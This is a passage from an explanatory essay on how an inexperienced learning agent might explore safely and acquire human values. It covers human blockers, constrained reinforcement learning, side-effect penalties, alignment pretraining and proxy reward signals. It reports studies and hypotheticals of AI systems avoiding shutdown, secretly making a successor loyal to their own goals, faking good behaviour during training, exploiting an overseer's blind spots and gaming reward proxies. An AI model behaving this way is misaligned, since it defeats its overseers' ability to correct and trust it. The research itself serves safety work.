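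They describe a subtler gap, using the example of a mentor who chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin. If one action yields more reward, the agent comes to favour it, however high β is. Someone observing the choices will eventually be 99 per cent sure that they do not come from a fair coin, and reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event. Under the theorem, the agent is unlikely to take the final action that convinces the observer, so the mentor probably takes it. Something similar could happen with a more serious event if the agent's ordinary actions brought the event close and an unsuspecting mentor then caused it.

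More recent theory relaxes Kosoy's restriction to a finite world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) left open whether an agent with one life and irreversible actions could keep both its regret and its requests for help growing more slowly than time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) that it can, even with infinitely many states, if it can ask a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. The difficulty for an infant agent is telling which states are similar. A pan of hot oil looks like a pan of water to a robot with no concept of oil, so the robot would apply the mentor's lesson about water to the oil.

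### A person who blocks bad moves

A person can also let the agent explore on its own and step in only to stop disasters. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games. The catastrophes they chose were moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched every frame of the first 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

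Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replayed part of the easy first level. The Blocker stopped the agent from doing this in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise danger in that unusual position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version allowed a twentieth as many deaths.

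Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. Those agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the network forgot what it had learned. Long after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move still swung between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers froze the network's weights and made it always choose its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophic moves. An infant agent cannot use that remedy, because it has to keep learning.

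Human time is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time is short because a beginner agent attempts a catastrophe every 166 frames. An agent that already mostly avoided catastrophes would attempt one about every 100,000 frames, so the person would need to watch for 110 days to collect the same number of examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

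In robotics, learned overseers have since taken over more of the supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most earlier systems a human operator still had to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. In its system, a second learning agent does these jobs and trains alongside the robot's policy, though a human can still take over if needed. This saves labour, but the second agent is also inexperienced at first.

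Cohen and colleagues point out that blocking can fail because people may not recognise a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions as dangerous, even though they would never carry it out themselves. Delegation avoids this problem because a mentor who chooses the actions keeps the agent away from such sequences without having to understand them. Where a person can reliably recognise danger as it arises, Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking because it interferes less with the agent.

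### Staying within stated limits

The strongest practical results of 2026 come from agents that explore within constraints, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent draws a finite number of plausible models of how its actions affect the world, and its plans must satisfy the constraints in all of them. This is a practical method related to Cohen and Hutter's pessimism. Under certain regularity conditions, it keeps the agent safe throughout learning with high probability, and it worked in simulation and on real robots.

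*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for agents that learn from people's judgements. Each update uses at most half of the safety margin that, with high confidence, remains. The probability that every policy tried over T updates stays within its constraints is at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is a small failure probability. If δ is one in a million, that probability is at least 99.9 per cent for 1,000 updates.

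In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit on safety violations holds throughout training only if the first policy is safe. Otherwise, violations decline to that limit over time. The method produced controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone that transferred directly from simulation, where falls cause no physical damage. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to start with a safe policy, so an infant agent training on real hardware would need a safe first policy from another source.

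These methods also need someone to supply the constraints. "Keep the gripper below 40 degrees" is easy to write on the first day, for the same reason that the sugar reward was. "Do not humiliate anyone" is harder to write as a constraint, and a robot could humiliate someone while staying within every limit on force and temperature.

### Penalising large changes

Another way to limit an agent is to discourage any large effect, without saying which effects are bad. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be completely random, and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve them. Spilling paint, for example, interferes with many possible goals, so avoiding such actions probably also protects the goal that the designers should have specified.

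For each extra goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could achieve on that goal after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty / scale

The designer sets the strength of the penalty by choosing λ. In one of Turner and colleagues' grids, a crate stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the crate into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route avoids this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three extra goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the crate into the corner changes these values to 4, 7 and 1, so the penalty before scaling is 6 + 1 + 3 = 10, and the scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. With a λ of 0.67, the push subtracts 0.67 × 10/20, or about 0.34, from the agent's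 reward. A sideways step that changes the values by only 0.4 in total subtracts about 0.01. The reward for reaching the goal is 1 by either route, so the agent takes the longer one.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve, partly to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so hiding from its programmer just before a shutdown would greatly increase what it could achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

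Turner and colleagues tested several agents on five small grids. The agents had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, stopping a pallet on its way to someone, and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it. Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
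|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, no planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, planning ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough in the crate grid. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their way of measuring change. The version without planning failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch changes the agent's prospects only slightly after one step. The large change comes when the shutdown would have happened, so the agent has to look ahead to detect it. The version that passed could look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its grid, which an infant agent would not have.

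The first doubt about the method was whether it would work outside tiny grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a set of larger and constantly changing test worlds, said such penalties needed more research before they could handle environments like these. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). With just one random extra goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, though not all.

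The designer also has to choose λ, and in the original grids an agent with a λ above 1 never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any scoring function and adjusts λ while the agent runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a limit is useful for broken plates but less reassuring for house fires, because the first fire may leave nothing to protect afterwards.

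For an infant agent, the most serious objection is that the agent has to learn the penalty. It cannot know how a trapped crate affects its options until it has learned the relevant Q-values. In the grid experiments, it learned them by acting entirely at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes, and partly at random for the rest. Turner and colleagues say that they are concerned with how the finished policy behaves, and that other methods would have to keep the agent safe during training. Doing nothing must also be safe, and it may not be for a robot holding a pan of hot oil over someone's foot.

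Some harms barely change what the agent can do. If the robot repeats a private conversation to a visitor, it can still reach every cupboard and jar in the kitchen, so random goals about cupboards and jars would produce almost no penalty. To avoid such harms, the robot needs to know something about people.

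## Can an agent learn the concepts before it acts?

An agent could learn a good deal about people before it acts through passive learning, in which it predicts recorded data and doesn't choose any actions. Designers could show an infant agent only recordings until its world-model contains concepts such as "person" and "harm", and then let it act. Byrnes mentions this, with a "maybe", as one way to ease the bootstrapping problem. He hopes an agent will understand human flourishing long before it is willing and able to undermine its designers' plans, and a passive first stage might lengthen the time between the two.

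For the kitchen robot, the programmers would disconnect the motors, turn off the planner and the value function, and play several years of video from other people's kitchens. The world-model learns by predicting the next frame. Patterns for "person", "hot" and "afraid" make it easier to predict what a man will do with a smoking pan, so training tends to produce them. If the videos include speech, the world-model also has to capture what words mean. Byrnes expects an AGI that had seen plenty of human language to have the concept of human flourishing, because it would need that concept to understand people who use the phrase.

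A robot in this stage can't fall into a trap, because it doesn't act. It also avoids the loop in which preferring empty kitchens kept it from learning about people, because its preferences don't change what a recording shows. Programmers can also choose recordings full of human life, whereas a purely curious agent might study clouds forever.

### What recordings leave out

Video shows what happens when people act, which can differ from what happens when the robot acts. Suppose people in the videos find sugar nine out of ten times they open a cupboard to get it, because they mostly know where they keep it. The world-model learns to predict a 0.9 probability of sugar whenever a cupboard is opened. If the robot then opens cupboards in an unfamiliar house where one in ten contains sugar, this prediction will be badly wrong, because the robot doesn't know where the sugar is kept.

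A few trials would correct this, but trials are a form of exploration and carry the same dangers. The passive stage still helps. A robot that has watched thousands of people cook can probably tell a pan of hot oil from a pan of water, so it is less likely to apply a mentor's lesson about one to the other.

Recordings also give the agent little reason to learn that there is a real world around it. A world-model trained on films and news footage would probably learn to tell them apart, since camera cuts and background music help it predict the next frame. A model trained on text can likewise learn to distinguish novels from news reports. But neither model has to learn that it will one day be in a room with people. When the programmers connect the model to a robot's camera, it might treat the kitchen as one more video. If they then made human flourishing its goal, it might care as much about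 the characters in a soap opera as about the family at the table. Byrnes thinks it particularly important that an AGI treats the real world as real and YouTube videos as not real. He thinks this might require some training in a robot body, which could put careful developers at a competitive disadvantage.

Prediction doesn't supply goals either. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that a cortex with nothing to steer it could only build a world-model. It would learn what is true but not what ought to be, and he accepts Hume's view that nobody can derive the second from the first. He gives the example of MuZero, which would produce random outputs forever, without developing any moral goals, if its reward function always returned 0. The lack of goals makes the passive stage safer, because the agent has none to protect from its programmers, but the programmers must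 still give it one afterwards.

It is also unclear how much an agent can learn by prediction alone. Byrnes describes a mathematician who becomes less likely to try a proof strategy on similar problems after it fails. Byrnes counts this as reinforcement learning, and thinks people need it both to gain expertise and to apply that expertise. If he is right, an agent might have to learn by reward which thoughts are worth pursuing before it could master a difficult concept such as consent.

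A possible compromise is to allow the agent only very limited actions. Byrnes expects an AGI to need some ability to act, but perhaps no more than calling up a particular book and opening it at a particular passage. He doubts that it needs a whole body, citing Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. An agent that could only choose its own reading could do far less damage than one with a gripper. But it would still be acting, and every reward for a well-chosen book would attach valence to some concept.

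### Language models as the existing case

Developers already train language models in roughly this order. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Its error on each token is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Developers then train the model as an assistant, using example conversations and judgements about which answers are better. They often add reinforcement learning so that it can carry out tasks as an agent.

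Two studies have examined when moral concepts appear during pretraining, using 37 copies of OLMo-2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, saved over its first 36,000 training steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe distinguished sentences that differed in a single morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". Its average accuracy across the model's layers passed 70 per cent by step 1,000 and levelled off near 97 per cent. On a harder test, with sentences whose moral meaning depended on a combination of words, accuracy passed 70 per cent at around step 5,000, slightly before a probe for syntax did, but levelled off near 77 per cent.

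*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracks the directions in a network's activity that correspond to six "moral foundations", themes such as loyalty, authority and sanctity that some psychologists consider basic to moral judgement. In the untrained network these directions were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.29 by step 36,000 of training and about 0.26 in the fully trained model, so the general arrangement formed early, although the directions continued to separate gradually.

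Later training seems to modify this structure rather than create it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds separate directions for five moral foundations in seven families of models that had learned only to predict text. Training them as assistants changed the strength of those directions.

These results support the idea that prediction can teach moral concepts, at least in a rudimentary form. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, and a model can tell "betrayed" from "greeted" without understanding betrayal well. The 77 per cent score on the harder test suggests that a small model's grasp of moral meaning was still patchy at this early stage.

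Language models also differ from the kitchen robot in how their predictions lead to behavior. The robot's world-model might predict that a man will throw a plate, but the robot won't throw one unless its planner selects that action. A language model produces text by sampling from its own predictions, so if it predicts an insult, it may write one. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and regards it as profoundly different from human imitation. Passive learning therefore gives a language model habits of behavior as well as concepts, so developers have a reason to be careful about what text they train it on.

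### Putting values into pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn about bad text without learning to write it. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million weights, on 3.32 billion tokens. In the most successful method, a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence based on the score. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. To generate text, the researchers started the model with the "good" marker, so that it continued the way good sentences usually do.

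The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the markers, about a thirteenth as much. Models that saw the markers only during the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens did worse than models that saw them throughout. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports a similar pattern with other prompts designed to provoke bad text. Training with markers throughout always beat using them for only the last 330 million tokens, and usually beat using them for only the last 1.6 billion. However, the same classifier marked the training text and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned its quirks.

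Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied several safety measures while pretraining models with 1.7 billion weights, then checked whether the effects lasted. They tracked the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complied with. Immediately after pretraining, the rate was 44 per cent for a standard model and 11 per cent for one with safety pretraining. Safety training as assistants brought every model's rate close to zero. After further training on ordinary school maths problems, the standard model's rate rose to 38.8 per cent, while the safety-pretrained model's rate rose only slightly.

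Maini and colleagues tested the measures step by step, recording the rate after the maths training. Removing all but the safest text raised the rate from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. They attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe material and so being unable to learn how to respond to it. Rewriting some of the unsafe text to explain its context and dangers lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. One rewrite turned a caption about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation between a child and a parent. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered the rate to 25.1 per cent, and moral lessons in the style of educational web pages lowered it to 20.0 per cent.

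The researchers also inserted a warning marker into unsafe passages, so that a search procedure could discard continuations that seemed likely to lead to the marker during generation. The rate after maths training was about 8 per cent when the marker was in the pretraining text, and about 30 per cent when they introduced it only in later training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, addressed the worries about infant agents more directly, because they tested choices involving deception, power and resistance to shutdown. They asked whether a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems learns to predict treachery from an AI assistant and behaves accordingly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality or longer documents. They trained one model on the ordinary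 text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, they added about 1 per cent of invented documents to the ordinary text, showing AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model had to design its own successor. It could make the successor follow the developers' stated goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Some questions came from articles, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents about those. Before any training as assistants, the models chose the bad action this often:

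| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories worked even on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than answers to particular cases. Filtering helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment, which removed text about AI, but did harm in Maini and colleagues' experiment, which removed unsafe text of every kind. In both experiments, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and many of the good stories showed an AI considering the bad action before rejecting it. This suggests that it would be a mistake to shield an infant agent from bad examples, because an agent that has never seen an example of deceit may not develop much of a concept of honesty.

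### Whether the effects survive later training

Tice and colleagues trained all four models as assistants in the same way, on 2.15 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action on 34 per cent of the article questions and the model with good stories on 9 per cent. The model with bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

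The stories also worked when they came late. Assistants that had read good stories throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for those that had read them only in an extra final stage, which made up about 1 per cent of the whole. This is some evidence against the view that values must be taught from the beginning, which Korbak and colleagues' results seemed to support. But Korbak and colleagues wanted to suppress a habit that the model had picked up from thousands of writers, while Tice and colleagues were teaching a model how one kind of character behaves. It may be easier to teach a model a new character late in training than to remove a habit it already has.

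The effects of values in pretraining have survived later training on example conversations, preferred answers and harmless maths. But Tice and colleagues found that their good stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which language models sometimes become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They did not test reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading developers now use widely. They also trained each kind of model only once, and their questions offered only two answers. The models' answers were predictions of what an AI assistant would choose, which could differ from what the models would do over a long task with real tools.

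### Does this do away with infancy?

The optimistic argument is that a language model learns human moral concepts by reading, before it can do anything dangerous. On this view, the model already has some concept of honesty by the time developers train it to act, and they need only strengthen the right pattern. The moral probes support the first claim, since they detected traces of moral meaning within a few thousand training steps. The pretraining experiments support the second, since the models' early dispositions were still visible after training as assistants.

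Tice and colleagues give another reason why the order matters. A model that starts its later training with poor values might settle on a wrong goal early, realise that it is in training, and pretend to be well behaved to keep that goal. Starting with better values might prevent this. They didn't test this idea, but if it is right, it would address the fear that an infant agent's first preferences will persist through later training.

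Byrnes accepts part of this, writing that language models can arguably follow common-sense instructions. A coding assistant asked to remove memory leaks from a program usually doesn't delete the whole program, though he adds that it sometimes might. But he objects that the models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people, which is why they tend to act as people would and also why they can't work things out far beyond what people already know. A system that could do so would need reinforcement learning, with rewards for plans that succeed. Those rewards would give valence to whatever helped the plans succeed, and the designers would again have to worry about what the agent was coming to want.

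As evidence of the limits, he notes that a large group of humans could invent language from nothing, while language models can do so only if their training data already contains language. He also wrote, at the start of 2026, that they were far from being able to found a company and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue without help. The second example is weaker evidence, because language models have improved quickly since then and failure at one very long task doesn't establish what later models will be unable to do.

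Emergent misalignment is better evidence for the safety part of his argument. A model that has behaved well for a long time can start behaving badly after a modest amount of further training, even though it knew what people mean by "harm" all along.

Much depends on how developers combine learning from human text with learning from rewards. If an agent gets most of its ability from text and a little from rewards, it has largely learned the concept of honesty before it starts to act, and the remaining problem is to make honesty its goal. If it gets most of its ability from rewards instead, over a much longer period of trial and error, it may gradually lose the habits it copied from people. Experiments on models with a few billion weights and no reinforcement learning can't show how much reward training would be too much. An agent that learned from scratch by acting, as Byrnes expects a brain-like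 AGI to do, would get none of the benefits of learning from text first unless its programmers also gave it a passive learning stage.

A designer could also add no rewards and use conventional planning software to query the trained world-model. One reader suggested a version of this to Byrnes, in which people would run each plan through the world-model and screen out the harmful ones. Byrnes replied that a plan would be a list of perhaps a few thousand entries identified only by numbers, and asked how anyone could tell whether it would kill people. He estimates that a person consults and edits their own world-model about five times a second. If an inspector needed one minute for each of those thoughts, checking a single sixteen-hour day would take 200 days without a break.

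### Starting from a world-model that people can read

The inspector's job would be much easier if the entries had labels from the start. The best-known attempt to write such a world-model by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in the 1980s. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives examples of the facts in Cyc, such as that Isaac Newton is a famous historical figure who is no longer alive, that an apple falls if you let go of it, and that an apple is not bigger than a person. An infant agent doesn't know facts like the last two, which most encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already knows them.

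In *Let's buy out Cyc for use in AGI interpretability systems*, Byrnes says Cyc took more than 1,000 person-years of work. He liked the precision of its labels. As he understands it, Cyc splits an English word with dozens of meanings into dozens of separate entries, so "friend" in the Quaker sense has its own name.

If programmers could start the kitchen robot with such a world-model, it would contain entries for "person" and "consent" from the first day, and the programmers would know where to find them. They could use those entries to fill in the empty condition in the reward function, `reward = 1 if ???`. The robot could then value the right concept before it had done anything, so it would have no infancy with respect to that concept.

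However, Cyc's facts are sentences in a formal language, and the robot receives images. Knowing that a dropped apple falls doesn't help it recognise an apple. A learned network would have to connect the camera's output to the entry for "apple", and later to the entry for "consent", which has no characteristic look. If that network started with random weights, it would have to learn these connections from scratch, and much of the bootstrapping problem would return. In *Logic, Math and AI*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls Cyc a magnificent experiment, but says that above all it showed the need for methods beyond logic to represent and reason about the world.

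The labels might also matter less as the agent learned. Byrnes expects an AGI to keep expanding its world-model to terabytes and beyond, adding concepts that people could understand only after years of study, if at all. The robot might start with a hand-written entry for "consent" connected to forty rules. After a year among people, it might also have learned a much richer pattern, covering hesitation, politeness and pressure, and use that pattern for all its predictions. If the value were still attached to the hand-written entry, the robot would pursue a crude version of consent even though it understood a better one.

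When Byrnes first proposed buying Cyc and making it public, commenters doubted that it was worth the money. One estimated that it would cost about $25 million and thought researchers could get more for that money from existing language models, which can generate collections of common-sense facts automatically. Byrnes answered that he would welcome that, but didn't see how such a collection would end up with unambiguous labels. He has since marked the post as badly outdated. In *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, he says he has no special attachment to Cyc and that people should use machine learning if it can now do the job better and more cheaply.

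He still thinks the work is worth doing, partly because a list of well-defined concepts could help researchers look for the same concepts inside a world-model that an agent had learned for itself. But he thinks there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that future programmers would ignore even an excellent readable world-model, or that it would be only slightly better than a mediocre one.

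## How can a reward signal steer an agent towards a concept it has not yet learned?

On the kitchen robot's first day, its programmers cannot directly reward it for attending to people, but they can reward it whenever its camera shows three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth. A detector for this pattern needs no learning, and in most homes it would react mainly to faces. Its output is a proxy signal, one that tends to coincide with the intended concept and can guide learning before the robot has learned that concept.

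Animals appear to rely on such detectors too, since a genome can't refer to a concept the animal hasn't learned yet, such as "mother". Experiments on newborn babies and chicks show how effective a crude substitute for the concept can be.

### Newborn babies and faces

Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' Preferential Tracking of Face-Like Stimuli and Its Subsequent Decline*, tested babies in their first hour of life. An experimenter slowly moved a head-shaped board around each baby's field of view and measured how far the baby's eyes and head followed it. The babies followed a board with a simple drawn face further than a blank board or one with the same features scrambled. In older infants, this preference faded during the second month.

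Mark Johnson and John Morton explained these results with a theory of two systems, Conspec and Conlern. Conspec works from birth, probably through pathways below the cortex, and contains little more than the rough layout of a face. When something with that layout appears at the edge of the baby's view, Conspec turns the baby's eyes and head toward it. Conlern, the cortical system that does the learning, then receives several seconds of images of a real face. After hundreds of such episodes, it has had far more practice with faces than with ceilings and can tell one person from another. Johnson and Morton suggested that the early preference fades because the maturing cortex takes control of where the baby looks.

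The newborn's face detector may be even cruder than earlier researchers thought. Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002) found that newborns also prefer patterns that look nothing like faces, as long as more of the elements are in the upper half. If most top-heavy patterns near a newborn are faces, either kind of detector will provide the right training data, so an engineer doesn't need to know which account is right.

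### Chicks and their mothers

Many young birds learn what their mother looks like soon after hatching and then follow her, a process called filial imprinting. Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him instead. Johnson and Horn (1988), in *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks*, tested what chicks prefer before they have seen anything by raising them in darkness and then letting them choose between stuffed animals. The chicks preferred an intact junglefowl to one with its parts jumbled, but they did not prefer it to a duck, or even to a polecat, which eats chicks. They seemed to be responding to a rough arrangement of head and neck.

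*Predispositions and Preferences* (Horn and McCabe, 1984) reviews experiments in which researchers damaged one region of the chick forebrain. Chicks trained to follow a red box lost most of their preference for it, but chicks trained on a stuffed junglefowl were much less affected. This suggests that the region stores what the chick learns, while the attraction to hen-like shapes depends on another part of the brain.

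When a chick hatches under a real hen, the detector and the forebrain work together. The chick approaches something with a head and neck, which keeps the hen in view. Its forebrain then learns her colour, her markings and how she looks from behind, so the chick can follow her even when the detector alone would not pick her out. Intact chicks can also learn to follow a red box, so the detector biases what they learn but doesn't guarantee it. This system could evolve to depend on a hen being present because eggs rarely hatch without one.

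In both these cases, the detector mainly affects which data the animal learns from. A blob detector could do the same for the robot. If the robot received a small reward for each face-like pattern, it would spend more time with people, and its world-model would learn more about people. This would counteract its preference for empty kitchens. The value function would also give some valence to the new "person" pattern, because people tend to produce blobs. But the reward function would still score blobs, and the value function would keep adjusting to that score. For the robot to value people themselves, something has to connect the reward to the learned pattern.

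### Correlation-guided proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, has proposed a way to make this connection, which he calls "correlation-guided proxy matching". Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) quotes and discusses the proposal and includes Cannell's replies. In Cannell's account, an innate circuit in an evolutionarily old part of the brain computes a simple approximation of a concept that the cortex will typically develop later. Once the cortex has developed its own representation of the concept, that representation and the old circuit tend to be active at the same time. The old circuit can use this correlation to locate the representation and connect to it.

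The robot's programmers could imitate this with a short program. Suppose they record 1,000 moments in the kitchen. A person is present in 200 of them, but is facing the camera in only some, so the blob detector fires in 80. Electrical sockets also have three dark holes in a triangle. The camera gets a close view of one in another 20 moments, and the detector fires every time. By now the world-model has thousands of unlabelled entries. The program calculates the correlation between the detector and each entry, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they are always active together:

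correlation = (N × both − D × A) / √(D × (N − D) × A × (N − A))

Here N is the number of moments, D is the number in which the detector fires, A is the number in which the entry is active, and "both" is the number in which both happen. For the entry that stands for people, the formula gives (1,000 × 80 − 100 × 200) / √(100 × 900 × 200 × 800), or 0.50, and for the entry that stands for sockets it gives 0.43. If those were the only candidates, the program would choose the entry for people and connect the reward function to it. The robot would then get its reward even for a person with her back turned, whom the blob detector could never have recognised. The programmers could then remove the detector.

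Cannell's example is sexual attraction. He suggests that innate circuits that detect simple humanoid shapes and symmetry help the brain find the richer visual concept it has learned. Byrnes thinks the general idea is very much on the right track, but isn't sure about the example. He says something has to link the innate circuits to learned concepts, but in this case the link might involve smell or a sense of the other person's body instead of vision.

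He also argues that animals would need such signals because they cannot learn where to live by trial and error. The penalty for wandering into the wrong habitat comes rarely and is often fatal. An animal may notice nothing for days and then be eaten, drown or freeze. A fixed circuit that makes some kinds of scenery pleasant would keep it in safer places while it learns. The infant agent has the same problem with traps, and a proxy signal could help in the same way, provided that the designers know in advance roughly what the dangerous places look like.

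### How the match can go wrong

The match depends on where the agent has spent its time. Suppose the robot still prefers empty kitchens, so that people appear in only 50 of the 1,000 moments and the detector fires for them in 20 of those. The correlation for people then falls to 0.42 and the correlation for sockets rises to 0.70, so the program would connect the reward to sockets. A bedroom full of dolls could mislead it in a similar way.

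Choosing the concept that correlates most strongly with the detector may also select one the designers don't want. In the original kitchen, the world-model might contain an entry for "face turned toward the camera" as well as one for "person". If that entry were active in 100 moments, including the 80 in which the detector fired for people, its correlation would be 0.78, compared with 0.50 for "person". The robot would then value being looked at and lose interest in anyone who turned away.

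Designers could reduce these errors by using several detectors that fail in different ways. A blob detector may respond to a socket and miss a person whose back is turned, but a speech detector could avoid both errors. An entry in the world-model that correlated with blobs, speech and footsteps would be more likely to stand for people than one that correlated with blobs alone. However, a television also produces all three, and someone who uses a wheelchair and communicates by signing produces only one. The learned concept may still include that person, but only if the world-model already grouped her with other people.

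Timing also matters, because an agent can learn to satisfy the detector itself. While blobs still earn a reward, the robot might learn to draw three dots on a card and hold it up to the camera. Fixed detectors in animals have the same weakness. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found in 1950 that herring gull chicks, which peck at a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. If the robot started showing itself the card before the program matched the reward to a concept, most of its data would be pictures of dots, and the program would match the reward to dots. The programmer therefore has to make the match after the agent has learned the concept but before it learns to exploit the proxy, and it may learn to exploit the proxy first.

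Cannell suggests that researchers could also get detectors from a trained agent, by finding the circuits with which it models other agents and their values. Used as proxies for the next agent, these circuits would be much closer to the intended concept than three blobs are. Byrnes calls this a perfectly good idea but sees no strong reason to believe it will definitely work. He would also like to judge a whole plan by whether people would be happy with what the resulting agent wants, since a particular proxy in a particular training environment is unlikely to produce exactly the desires the designers had in mind.

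### Which concept should the proxy lead to?

Cannell wants the agent to end up valuing other agents' "empowerment", which roughly means having many options in the future. Health, money, knowledge and friends all give a person more options, so an agent that cared about empowerment could help people without knowing exactly what they wanted. He argues that, for the distant future, giving someone more options now amounts to serving whatever they will value then.

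Byrnes objects that people want options in order to use them. Someone who spends her savings on a year of travel has fewer options afterwards. An agent that always wanted her to have more options later would never want her to spend anything, and might try to remove her desire to travel. Byrnes worries in particular that if automatic contracts coordinated people better than trust did, such an agent might install the contracts and remove people's feelings of friendship.

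Cannell replies that the designers could set a date. An agent that wanted people to be as empowered as possible in 2048 would not care how they used that power in 2049. More generally, he would combine empowerment with a learned model of what people want in the short term, and with a conservative concept of "humanity" that would discourage the agent from changing people much. Byrnes agrees that a stable goal with a date would avoid the problem he had raised, but he suspects that if the other parts were good enough, empowerment would be unnecessary or even harmful.

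They also disagree about how much evolution had to build in. Cannell thinks a baby learns mainly from prediction, curiosity and a general drive to gain control. A baby discovers that it can control its limbs, and later that its parents' moods also affect what happens to it, so it tries to influence those too. On this view, a desire for social status doesn't require a separate circuit. Byrnes answers that a baby can't work out which actions will increase its future options. He thinks evolution supplied many separate drives, such as a fear of heights, which together approximate a drive for empowerment. He is convinced that a drive for status is one of them.

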